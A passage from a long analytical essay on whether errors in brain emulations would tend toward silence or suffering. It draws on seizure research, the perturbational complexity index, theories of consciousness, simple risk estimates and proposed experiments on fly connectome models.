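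Evidence from brain scans is mixed. Kilic, Jubeir and colleagues treated resting brain activity as movement among a small set of recurring patterns. In people with depression, more frequent but shorter visits to one of these patterns were associated with a loss of pleasure, and fewer switches between certain others were associated with more severe symptoms. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital and medical school where the team works, described this as possible "entrapment" in a 2026 announcement of the study. The short visits would fit a brain that keeps repeating the same sequence of patterns better than one stuck in a single pattern.

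The evidence that depression is an attractor is therefore much weaker than the evidence for seizures, and it comes from people whose brains mostly work. The feedback loops that Scheffer and colleagues describe need memory, beliefs about oneself, and activities that can change a mood. A badly damaged emulation might lack all of these, but a slightly damaged one could have them. It could also have an unresponsive body, few signs of safety and nobody to talk to, conditions that could trap even a healthy mind in a low mood.

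## Whether disordered activity in an emulation would be felt

An emulation could be very active and still feel nothing. Sandberg named two signs of this in a simulated animal. One is internal activity quite unlike the real animal's, which suggests a poor copy. The other, which Sandberg found more worrying, is something resembling a seizure.

Simulated brains with wrong settings often end up in a seizure-like state, as the fly network of Huang and colleagues did. Neurologists know a fair amount about what people experience during seizures, and this evidence only partly supports Sandberg's inference.

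### Seizures that spare awareness

*Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025), the current international classification, divides focal seizures, which begin in one part of the brain, by whether the patient's consciousness is preserved or impaired. Clinicians judge this by testing whether the patient responds to words and simple movement tasks during the seizure, and by asking afterwards what they remember. In many generalized seizures, which involve both sides of the brain from the start, the patient loses consciousness completely. In an absence seizure the person stares blankly for some seconds, and in a tonic-clonic seizure they stiffen and jerk.

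Focal seizures in which the patient remains aware can be frightening. *Autism Spectrum Disorder and Epilepsy* describes auras as typically accompanying these seizures, and lists fear among the sensations of an aura, along with strange smells, a rising feeling in the stomach and déjà vu.

The difference seems to depend on how far the disturbance spreads. In *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity* (2022), El Youssef, Jegou and colleagues analysed 36 seizures in 16 people with temporal lobe epilepsy who had electrodes inside their brains. Nine seizures left consciousness intact, seven altered it moderately and 20 altered it profoundly. For each electrode, the team calculated permutation entropy, a measure of how varied a signal is. Software takes a few successive readings, notes their order from lowest to highest, and counts how often each order occurs:

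entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of order i among the six possible orders of three readings. A signal that uses all six equally often scores 2.58 bits, while a monotonous rhythm that uses only two of them, equally often, scores 1 bit.

When patients stayed aware, entropy fell mostly in the temporal lobes. When they lost awareness, it fell across both hemispheres, including the association cortex, which combines information from different senses. One patient had both kinds of seizure, and the one that removed awareness involved more of the brain. A threshold of 0.135 for the average drop in entropy separated the nine mildest seizures from the 20 most severe. This result overstates the threshold's accuracy, because the team chose it using the same seizures, and the seven moderate ones fell on both sides of it.

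So a seizure is good evidence against consciousness in an emulation only if it has spread through much of the simulated brain. If the seizure is local and the rest of the emulation works, somebody could be awake and afraid. The other half of Sandberg's remark, that a seizure comes closer to something worrying, also depends on the rest of the emulation. Huang and colleagues produced seizure-like activity with very simple neurons and roughly inferred wiring, so a simulation can produce such activity without being much like a brain.

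The human evidence also has a gap, because the clinical test relies partly on memory, and temporal lobe seizures often disrupt the structures that form memories. Some patients may feel terror and not remember it a minute later. Beniczky and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with responsiveness, which patients can show only if they can still control their movements.

### Measuring the response to a pulse

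The perturbational complexity index is the best-tested measure of consciousness that does not depend on memory or behaviour. Casali (2013) introduced it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. It measures how varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is.

A coil held against the head delivers the pulse, which makes some neurons in the cortex fire, and 60 electrodes on the scalp record the response. Software averages the responses to many pulses and estimates which points on the cortex reacted during the first 300 milliseconds. It stores the result as a grid, with a row for each point and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if that point was significantly active at that moment and 0 otherwise.

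A compression algorithm then breaks the grid into the fewest pieces it can, starting a new piece whenever it meets a sequence it hasn't seen before. The string 0101010101010101 needs only three pieces, because after the first 0 and the first 1 everything repeats. The equally long string 0001101001000101 needs six. If c is the number of pieces and L is the number of entries in the grid, the index is

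PCI = c log₂L / (L H)

H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of entries that are 1. Dividing by H corrects for how much of the grid is active, and a large grid of random entries would score about 1.

A brain can score low in two ways. The response may stay near the coil, leaving most of the grid empty, or it may spread everywhere in the same form, filling the grid with a repetitive pattern. Casali's team saw both in one sleeping volunteer. A moderate pulse caused a brief local response and a score of 0.21. A much stronger pulse set off a slow wave across the cortex, but the score was still only 0.23. The same person scored 0.51 when awake.

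The team tested 52 people in all, 32 of them healthy volunteers and 20 with brain injuries.

| State | Range of the index |
|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost completely paralysed) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious after brain injury | 0.32–0.49 |
| Light propofol sedation | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep midazolam sedation | 0.23–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (awake but apparently unaware) | 0.19–0.31 |
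| Dreamless stages of sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |

The "dreamless" label is approximate, because people sometimes dream outside rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. One volunteer tested during REM sleep scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking.

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) found a cut-off that correctly classified every conscious and unconscious condition in 150 people who could later confirm whether they had been conscious. The cut-off is 0.31, according to Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*. Casarotto's team applied it to 38 minimally conscious patients and detected 94.7% of them. Sinitsyn's team in Moscow repeated the test with different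 patients and detected 11 of 12.

Ketamine provides a further test because people anaesthetised with it don't respond but often dream. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* describes an experiment in which all six people given ketamine reported dreams and had scores like those of people awake. None of the six people given propofol or the six given xenon reported a dream, and their scores were low.

Casali's team did not measure anyone during a seizure, so the entropy results are the closest available evidence. They suggest that a widespread seizure would produce a low score, because a brain whose regions all repeat the same rhythm has little capacity for a varied response. The same reasoning applies to a saturated emulation, in which every neuron is already firing near its maximum.

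### The same index in a simulated brain

Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, applied the index to a simulated human cortex. Their model has 68 regions, connected according to brain scans. A few equations describe the average activity in each region. They stimulated one region at the front of the right hemisphere for 50 milliseconds and tracked how far the effect travelled. In the model's wakeful setting, the effect spread widely and lasted. In the settings for sleep and anaesthesia, only a few regions responded, mostly at once, and the index was lower. They ran each setting 60 times.

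The changes that switched the model between states were small enough to occur as systematic errors. To imitate drugs such as propofol, the team made inhibitory signals fade over 7 milliseconds instead of 5 and made excitatory cells tire more after each spike. The simulated cortex then alternated between bursts of firing and quiet, as a real cortex does under deep anaesthesia. If an emulation's makers chose those values by mistake, the emulation might be very active but have no experience. This is a third possible failure, besides silence and runaway activity, and it would make suffering less likely.

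The index would be hard to interpret in an emulation, though. Imitating drugs that block NMDA receptors, such as ketamine, lowered the index in the model, but people on ketamine have high scores and dream. A simulated brain can therefore score low in a state where its biological counterpart would be having experiences. A high score would not prove that an emulation has experiences either, since hardly anyone would conclude that the model, which consists of 68 sets of averages, is awake.

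The index is hard to use in hospitals because it needs at least 60 electrodes and complex statistics, according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*. An emulation's makers could record every simulated cell, but they would have no group of emulations whose reports they already trusted. Casarotto's team needed such a group of people to find the cut-off. In rats, the index can't be checked against reports at all, although researchers have reproduced it and *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* describes how it drops sharply under anaesthesia.

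### Experience without output

The two locked-in patients in Casali's sample could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, yet they scored as high as healthy people. An emulation with a working brain but no working connection to its virtual body would lack even these eye movements. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* groups locked-in syndrome with sleep and ketamine anaesthesia as states in which people can have experiences they cannot report at the time.

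Some patients who seem unaware may be conscious. Casarotto and colleagues tested 43 people in a vegetative state and found nine with scores in the conscious range. Sinitsyn and colleagues found four among 11 patients in Moscow, whose bedside scores did not distinguish those four from the rest. Of the three high-scoring patients the team could follow, one had become minimally conscious six months later and two had not improved. Across both studies, 13 of 54 patients, or about 24%, scored in the conscious range. A high score is therefore a reason to suspect hidden experience, but not proof of it.

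Observers could also misread a slow emulation. The Fudan simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed. At that rate, a two-second scream would take four minutes, and someone who watched the virtual face for a few seconds would see almost no movement.

Sandberg told Live Science that settling whether software can suffer may require building a human emulation and asking it whether it feels conscious and is in pain. This would be most informative if the emulation's speech and memory were intact. Without speech it might be unable to answer, and without memory it might deny having felt something it had already forgotten. Even a fluent "yes" would be limited evidence, because the copied circuits in an accurate emulation would produce the same description of pain that the original person would give, and people who think simulations can't feel would expect the same answer.

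### What theories of consciousness imply for a half-working emulation

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed, people become conscious of information when a network that includes the frontal and parietal cortex broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. An emulation without working long-range connections could process a pain signal locally and feel nothing. Tracing software probably loses long fibres more often than short ones, so if this theory is right, a common kind of reconstruction error would tend to remove experience. El Youssef and colleagues describe how a seizure could have the same effect by synchronizing distant regions so closely that they can no longer exchange information.

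Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires less for experience. It holds that signals from the eye first pass forward through the visual areas without being experienced, and that experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. This feedback can occur within the sensory cortex, so losing the frontal lobes or the long fibres wouldn't necessarily end experience. A simulation of the visual areas alone might meet this condition, although a supporter of the theory could reasonably reply that crude model neurons don't reproduce the right kind of feedback.

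Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. For an emulation, the relevant causes and effects are the physical ones in the machine running it. An ordinary computer updates simulated neurons by passing numbers through processors whose physical connections are nothing like a brain's. According to the theory, even a flawless emulation on such a machine would have practically no consciousness, but a chip with a physical unit for each neuron and a physical link for each synapse might have a great deal.

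Tononi helped develop the complexity index, which draws on the same idea as his theory, that consciousness needs both integration and variety. But the index measures patterns of activity, which a simulation can reproduce on any hardware. An emulation on an ordinary computer could therefore score 0.6 and still feel nothing, according to his theory.

Under the theory, a neuron that is quiet but able to fire still contributes to consciousness, because it affects what the system could do next. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have suggested that a cortex with almost no activity could have an experience without any particular content. An emulation that fell silent on brain-like hardware might therefore still be conscious, though there is no obvious reason for an experience without content to be unpleasant.

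| Theory | Only local circuits work | All regions fire in step | Cells are silent but able to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | No experience | Probably none | None |
| Recurrent processing | Perhaps simple sensations | Probably none | None |
| Integrated information, on brain-like hardware | Perhaps several separate experiences | Little or none | Perhaps one without content |
| Integrated information, on an ordinary computer | Practically none | Practically none | Practically none |

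These entries are inferences, since the theories were mostly meant to explain healthy brains. Experiments have not yet shown which theory to trust. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of the workspace and integrated information theories on 256 people. Supporters of each theory had agreed on the predictions in advance, and some of the results counted against both theories. The theories do mostly agree about the column where all regions fire in step, as they would in an uncontrolled seizure.

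### The view that no simulation can feel

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that any of this applies to a digital emulation. He defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. Workspace and recurrent processing theorists, by contrast, usually assume that the right computation would produce experience in any material.

Seth argues that brains don't separate software from hardware. A neuron's activity changes its own structure and is tied up with the chemistry that keeps the cell alive, so there may be no self-contained program to copy. He also argues that a brain's most basic task is to keep its body alive by predicting and regulating things like heartbeat and blood chemistry, and that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. The regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. A computer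 running an emulation doesn't maintain itself this way. It would represent a metabolism without having one, just as a computer simulating a storm doesn't get wet.

The obvious objection is that a simulation can do some of what it simulates. A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. The dispute is over whether experience is more like wetness or more like addition, so the storm example doesn't settle it. Saad and Bradley use a series of neuron replacements to argue that experience follows function. Seth can reply that the series may be impossible, because no chip could do everything a living neuron does.

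If Seth is right, neither errors nor torture nor grief would make an emulation suffer. But his view gives no reason to expect errors to silence an emulation's circuits. A weaker version of the view could hold even if simulations can feel. If unpleasantness comes from regulating a body, an emulation with a detailed cortex but no simulated heartbeat, hormones or hunger might lack much of what makes pain bad.

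Mineault also denies that the virtual flies of September 2026 are conscious, but on the technical grounds that most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement and that the connectome leaves out many properties of real cells. The person who made the fly "play" the rhythm game Beat Saber, for example, admitted that the system had learned only one track, failed on others and made little use of what the fly could see.

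This argument shows convincingly that whatever happened on the screen was not a fly's experience of playing the games. It is less decisive about the simulated connectome, because a dreaming person has experiences without a complete loop from sensation to movement. The missing cell properties are the better argument, and they amount to Sandberg's first sign, a simulation that isn't close to the animal. Modellers are now trying to add these properties, so this argument will weaken as the models improve. The objection from biological naturalism would still apply to a perfect virtual fly.

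### Whether suffering needs less organisation than thought

If an emulation can feel at all, a badly damaged one might still suffer after losing the ability to think. Delirium can be very distressing even though it disrupts thinking, and the children Merker described reacted to things they disliked despite having almost no cortex. The fear in an epileptic aura can arise without a reason, and often isn't about anything in particular.

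Some suffering is more complex. Despair about the future requires an idea of the future, and Metzinger's conditions for suffering include a model of oneself, though a crude one would be enough. Under global workspace theory, any experience requires a lot of working brain, but a pain requires no more than a thought. A coherent line of thought also needs memory and language to keep working from one moment to the next, while a pain can be over in a second.

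Brain scans of injured patients suggest where the lower limit might be. In *Perception of pain in the minimally conscious state with PET activation*, Boly and colleagues (2008) strongly stimulated a nerve at the wrist with electricity. In five minimally conscious patients, who were capable of very little that resembles thinking, the stimulation activated much the same network as in healthy people, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in how unpleasant pain is. In 15 vegetative patients, that network responded much more weakly. Laureys and colleagues had earlier found that vegetative patients' primary sensory cortex still responded but had become disconnected from the areas that normally receive its signals.

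An emulation could resemble either group. If its errors had cut off the sensory cortex from the rest of the brain, its pain circuits might respond to a virtual burn without anyone feeling pain. If the wider network had survived, the emulation might feel the burn even if it couldn't follow an instruction or remember its own name.

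## How to estimate the risk and what experiments would test it

Errors could tend toward silence and still cause a great deal of suffering. If nine out of ten faulty emulations fall silent, the amount of suffering depends on what happens in the tenth, how long it runs and how many others share its fault.

### From a share of runs to an amount of suffering

The probability that an error causes suffering is the product of three others:

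P(suffering) = P(organised) × P(felt, if organised) × P(unpleasant, if organised and felt)

The formula doesn't assume that the three are independent, because each probability applies only to runs that have already met the earlier conditions.

For illustration, if 10% of faulty runs had organised activity, something felt that activity in 20% of those, and the feeling was unpleasant in half of those, then 1% of faulty runs would involve an unpleasant experience. Nobody has measured any of these rates. Clinical rates, such as the 3–14% of stroke patients with central pain, can't replace them, because most of a stroke patient's brain still works.

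The table changes one value at a time.

| Assumption | Organised | Felt | Unpleasant | Suffering runs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Errors silence almost everything | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Most runs stay organised | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 900 |
| No simulation can feel | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Organised activity is usually felt | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 450 |
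| Most felt activity is neutral or pleasant | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| All felt activity is unpleasant | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 200 |

With these starting values, the estimate would only double even if every run that stayed organised produced distress. It could rise almost tenfold if more runs stayed organised. The estimate therefore depends more on how many runs stay organised than on the disputed question of whether distress is a default.

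The value of 0.2 for "felt" could be the fraction of organised runs in which something feels the activity, in which case about 100 runs will involve suffering. It could also be somebody's confidence that digital emulations can feel at all. In that case, 500 runs will involve suffering if emulations can feel and all organised activity is felt, and none will if they can't. The expected number is still 100, but the true number is either 0 or 500, and running more emulations won't reveal which.

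Counting runs also leaves out how bad the suffering is and how long it lasts. A simple measure that includes both multiplies each run's intensity by its duration in minutes and adds up the results. Suppose all 100 suffering runs rate 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers stop 99 of them after a minute, but the last one runs unnoticed for a year. The 99 short runs contribute 495 points, and the long one contributes 2,628,000. This measure treats ten minutes at intensity 1 as equal to one minute at intensity 10, which many people would reject, but the long run would make up most of the total on almost any measure.

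Estimates of the risk should use the time the emulation experiences. On fast hardware, a short test could be very long for the emulation. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of people. In one stage of testing, Emma experiences about 10 million years in just under two calendar years. At that speed, a fault that an engineer fixed after one minute would have lasted almost ten years for Emma.

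### Which faulty versions keep running

Developers run some faulty versions longer than others, and the versions they keep are unlikely to be a random sample. No one seems to have studied how this affects suffering, so the argument here is inferred from how modellers work now.

Modellers usually treat silence as a fault to correct. When Schuecker and colleagues tuned the macaque model, they required every population to be active and the whole network to be stable. Those conditions exclude both silence and saturation, the two outcomes least likely to involve suffering.

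A more recent case is the fly model in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026), which learns to associate odours with outcomes. At one point only 0.7% of its Kenyon cells, the neurons in which flies store odour memories, were active. That was too few to tell odours apart, so the modeller multiplied the strength of their main input by eight. This was sensible for a fly model, but if human emulations need similar repairs, their developers will keep adjusting quiet versions until they become more active.

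Suppose developers stop the 9,000 silent or disorganised runs in the example after one minute and let the 1,000 organised ones continue for a day. Organised activity would then occur in 10% of the runs but take up over 99% of the running time. If developers instead retuned every failure until it became organised, all the versions they kept would have organised activity. 10% instead of 1% of those versions would then suffer, with the other two values unchanged.

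Bradley and Saad's story includes this kind of tuning. Emma begins with settings averaged over many brains, and her processing is so incoherent that she can hardly be said to have beliefs. Engineers adjust her connectome by trial and error, and she passes through a long stage that resembles dreaming or psychosis before her thinking becomes coherent. The story is only an illustration, but it gives a plausible reason why tuning would take an emulation through the range between silence and normal function.

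Selection could also reduce suffering, because developers want emulations that work. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Carl Shulman, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicting that experiments in altering emulations would leave most of them impaired or mentally ill and make a few more productive. A company would presumably keep the productive few, and severe distress often makes people less productive.

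But developers can reject only the versions whose distress they notice. Bradley and Saad argue that a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is not the same as preventing suffering. Suppose 100 of 1,000 retuned versions suffer and half of those show it. If developers discard the 50 that show it, about 5% of the rest (50 of 950) still suffer. That is about half the 10% rate before the discards, but about five times the original 1%.

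### Errors that every copy shares

Random errors differ from one scan to the next, while a systematic error recurs wherever modellers use the same rule. Rules spread easily between models. Shiu and colleagues chose 0.275 millivolts per synapse for their fly model to match one feeding response. The odour-learning model uses the same figure, and so does *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which moved the fly model to a chip with brain-like circuitry.

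*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) keeps the rule that glutamate is inhibitory and adds the assumption that 7,213 neurons with no predicted transmitter are excitatory. It also doesn't correct a probable undercount of the Kenyon cells' outgoing synaptic links, which number about 37 per cell compared with about 200 in an earlier reconstruction. These choices are the same in every run of the model, whatever the random input. The review *Connectomes* notes more generally that mistakes in classifying transmitters carry over into a simulation's activity.

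The implications for suffering are again an inference. If 10,000 emulations came from separate scans, and each had an independent 1% chance that its random errors cause suffering, about 100 would suffer. The number would almost always be between 70 and 130. If instead the only error were one wrong setting shared by all 10,000, with a 1% chance that it causes suffering in all of them, the average would still be 100. But there would be a 99% chance that none suffer and a 1% chance that they all do.

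Copying one scan has a similar effect, because a synapse missed in that scan is missing from every copy. If a company sold a million copies of one emulation, they would all have the same random errors.

Shared errors are easier to correct once found, since one repair can fix every copy. Developers also need to examine only a few copies closely, whereas a clean result from one scan is weak evidence that another scan is free of random errors. But developers may copy an emulation widely before anyone has checked it for distress.

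### Virtual painkillers and missing circuits

Sandberg suggested to Live Science that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might be "way better than real painkillers" because programmers could omit the signals that correspond to pain.

A programmer should be able to prevent pain in an emulated rat whose virtual tail is pinched by blocking the signal where it enters the nervous system. This would help less with pain caused by an emulation error. Central post-stroke pain, for example, starts in damaged pathways of the brain or spinal cord, so blocking signals from the tail would not help. The programmer would have to interfere with later circuits, such as those in the insula and cingulate cortex, which also have other functions.

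Deliberately leaving out a whole pain system would be a structured error, and it could have the same side effects as an accidental one. The regions that normally receive pain signals might go quiet, or rebound if their synapses could adjust. The omitted circuit might also have been suppressing other activity. In the fly model, bitter taste suppresses feeding, so a modeller who removed the bitter-sensing neurons to spare the fly an unpleasant taste would also stop bitterness from suppressing feeding. Losing that suppression is harmless in a simulation, but nobody knows enough about human pain circuits to say that losing any suppression they provide would be harmless too.

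A safer version would weaken pain signals in small steps and leave the circuits in place. The makers could look for new activity after each step and reverse a change that went wrong. They would have to reverse it gradually too, since neurons that have adapted to weak input can overreact when the full signal returns.

Ars Technica also points out that Sandberg's proposal assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. Electrical stimulation of the cortex causes anxiety and nausea as well as pain, and a painkiller that blocked only pain would not prevent the anxiety or nausea.

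Bradley and Saad accept that disabling the pain centre of Emma, an emulation, might make her less susceptible to suffering, but they expect it to impair her ability to function. They compare it to the difficulty of preventing a person from ever entering one psychological state without changing the rest of their psychology. Their argument doesn't rule out a precise intervention, and people with pain asymbolia feel pain without finding it unpleasant and keep most of their other abilities. But nobody would know how to copy exactly the damage that causes asymbolia.

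They are also pessimistic about their own earlier proposal to monitor an emulation for signs of suffering. During much of her development, Emma's brain states would be far outside the normal human range, and neuroscientists would have little basis for judging which were painful. She might even be harmed in ways that no human can imagine. Each missing circuit makes this problem worse, because it makes the emulation less like any person who could report the same states.

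Another proposal is to compensate an emulation with enough pleasure to outweigh its suffering. Bradley and Saad object that this can't help the early versions, because developers would already have deleted them. Giving a later version a happy life doesn't repair the harm to an earlier one if the two are different individuals.

Linssen and Koene note that an emulated person who was suffering could ask the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups. To do this, the emulation would have to understand its situation and be able to communicate. If an operator suspected distress in an emulation that couldn't communicate, they could pause it instead. A paused emulation has no activity and so presumably no experience, and pausing gives the operator time to look for the fault without deleting anyone.

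Someone would have to be willing to pay for any of these safeguards. Bradley and Saad worry that companies would use competition as an excuse for treating emulations badly. Chomanski argues that several competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central authority, mainly because an emulation is vulnerable to whoever controls it. Both positions can hold if independent inspectors or hosts compete, and not only sellers, but the inspectors would still need a test for distress.

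### What the proposed test batteries leave out

Linssen and Koene propose the most detailed set of tests so far. They aim to measure fidelity, or how closely an emulation matches the original person, so that modellers can decide which biological details are worth including.

Some of the tests examine the network itself by measuring how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how closely cells synchronise, and how complex the response to a stimulus is. Others examine the emulated person. Mazes test navigation, and a peg board tests dexterity. In the N-back task, the person watches a sequence of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. Further tests cover language, planning, social understanding and personal memories. There are also tests of consciousness, including one of whether the person understands segments of a film, and a questionnaire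 about mystical experiences.

None of the tests Linssen and Koene name measures pain, fear or mood, so an emulation could pass the memory and planning tests while in constant pain. This gap is surprising because they warn that cheaper emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't exist in nature.

A pain scale and a depression questionnaire would be easy to add, but the results should be judged against an absolute limit on distress as well as against the original person's results. Linssen and Koene want an emulation to match the original rather than score as high as possible, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic. By that standard, a severely depressed emulation of a severely depressed person would pass.

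Linssen and Koene see a case for giving the first tests immediately after the upload, before the emulation's new circumstances change its personality and goals. Testing then is useful for measuring copying errors but could miss problems that develop slowly. In people, for example, central pain can begin months after a stroke. The makers would therefore need to repeat the distress tests over weeks or months of the emulation's own time.

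If an emulation couldn't speak, its makers could offer it a simple action that switched on a virtual painkiller, then see whether it used that action more than a similar one that did nothing. If it did, that would be evidence that the painkiller relieved something, though the painkiller might just be pleasant in itself. The test wouldn't detect suffering in an emulation that couldn't learn or act.

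According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the field has no shared criteria for evaluating emulations. They call for testing how an emulation behaves in a body and how it responds to controlled disturbances, as well as how well it predicts neural activity. Their report doesn't cover ethics or consciousness, but researchers could also use the disturbances it recommends to study what errors do.

### Experiments that researchers could run now

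*From Connection Loss to Collision* (Gao, 2026) describes the closest existing experiment. Gao used a model derived from the fly connectome to control a simulated animal escaping from a pursuer, then deleted some of the model's connections. Gao tested two ways of turning neural commands into movement, one proportional to the command and one more like an on-off switch. With half the connections deleted, the animal collided with the pursuer within a second in 11 of 48 runs using the proportional version, and in none using the switch version. The same kind of damage affected behaviour differently because the model was linked to the body differently. A warning based on the rate of commands caught only 2 of the 13 collisions across all levels of damage.

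Gao's experiment tested one kind of error and one kind of failure. A fuller experiment would use the model of Shiu and colleagues, or the newer one with a nerve cord, and add errors at rising doses:

- **Random errors:** delete 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of synapses, and separately add the same numbers of false ones.
- **Structured errors:** remove part or all of one cell type or pathway at a time.
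- **Systematic errors:** make all synapses progressively weaker or stronger, reverse the sign of one transmitter in a growing share of cells, or lengthen the time step.

The researchers should run each test with and without background activity, because a model with no spontaneous firing can hardly show release. They should also match the doses of different errors by their effect, since deleting 10% of synapses isn't obviously equivalent to making all synapses 10% weaker. For example, they could find the dose of each error that cuts the model's accuracy on feeding from 91% to 80%, then compare what else changed.

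Before starting, the experimenters would define four outcomes. A run is silent if too few neurons respond to support the behaviour, and saturated if most neurons fire near their maximum rate. It is normal if its activity falls within the range of the undamaged model. In the *Neuromorphic Simulation* test, for example, stimulating one set of neurons activated only a few hundred of about 140,000. A run is threat-like if neurons for escape or for rejecting bitter food fire without a threat or bitter taste.

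Researchers would also need to count false activity in feeding circuits. If errors activated feeding circuits as often as escape circuits, the threat-like runs would be evidence of general disorder rather than a bias towards distress. Runs that fit none of these descriptions should have their own category, so that nobody has to force them into another.

Measuring the rate of a rare outcome takes many runs. If an outcome never occurs in n runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so Gao's 0 collisions in 48 runs are compatible with a rate as high as about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 runs for each kind of error at each dose.

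To test the argument about selection, the researchers would then retune the runs that had fallen silent until their firing rates looked normal, and classify them again. If threat-like activity became more common after retuning, developers who retuned an emulation the same way could be making distress more likely.

The last stage would compare the models with living animals. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) points out that a connectome shows how neurons can affect one another but not how strongly they do so in a living fly. Researchers can silence a chosen cell type in a fly and check whether the animal does what the damaged model predicted. They should check again hours and days later, because a living brain may compensate or rebound in ways that a model with fixed synapses cannot. Scattered missing synapses and reversed transmitters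 would be much harder to reproduce in an animal, so the comparison would mostly cover structured errors, such as a silenced cell type.

Larval zebrafish are especially useful because researchers can record activity from nearly the whole brain of a living larva. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, several larval brains have been scanned in enough detail to show synapses, but researchers were still proofreading the wiring in 2025. Most zebrafish models don't yet cover the whole brain or use a connectome. *Dual-axis attribution of zebrafish tectal microcircuits for energy-efficient and robust neurocomputing* (2026) models the visual and motor system as 52 categories of neuron, with a probability of connection between each pair of categories. Researchers could remove a category or change all the connection strengths, but they couldn't test the effect of missing individual synapses because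 the model doesn't represent them. For now, the fly is the better animal for testing random errors.

These experiments would mainly improve estimates of how often organised activity remains after emulation errors. They would give weaker evidence about whether that activity would be unpleasant, and no evidence about whether anything would feel it.

| Result | Answer it would favour |
|---|---|
| Every kind of error mostly reduces activity, threat-like runs stay rare even after retuning, and animals with matching lesions also become less active | Silence |
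| Many different errors activate threat circuits more often than feeding circuits, the activity persists, and matching lesions have the same effect in animals | Suffering |
| Some errors silence the model and others produce threat-like activity, with the same pattern in several models and in animals | It depends on the error |
| The damaged models and the animals behave differently | None, because the models are not yet good enough |

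If the outcome depends on the kind of error, a project would need to know its mixture of errors before it could estimate its risk. Its researchers could measure part of that mixture by carefully proofreading a sample of the wiring and comparing it with what the software produced. They could then add these kinds of error to a fly model together, in the same proportions, because testing each kind separately would miss effects that appear only in combination.
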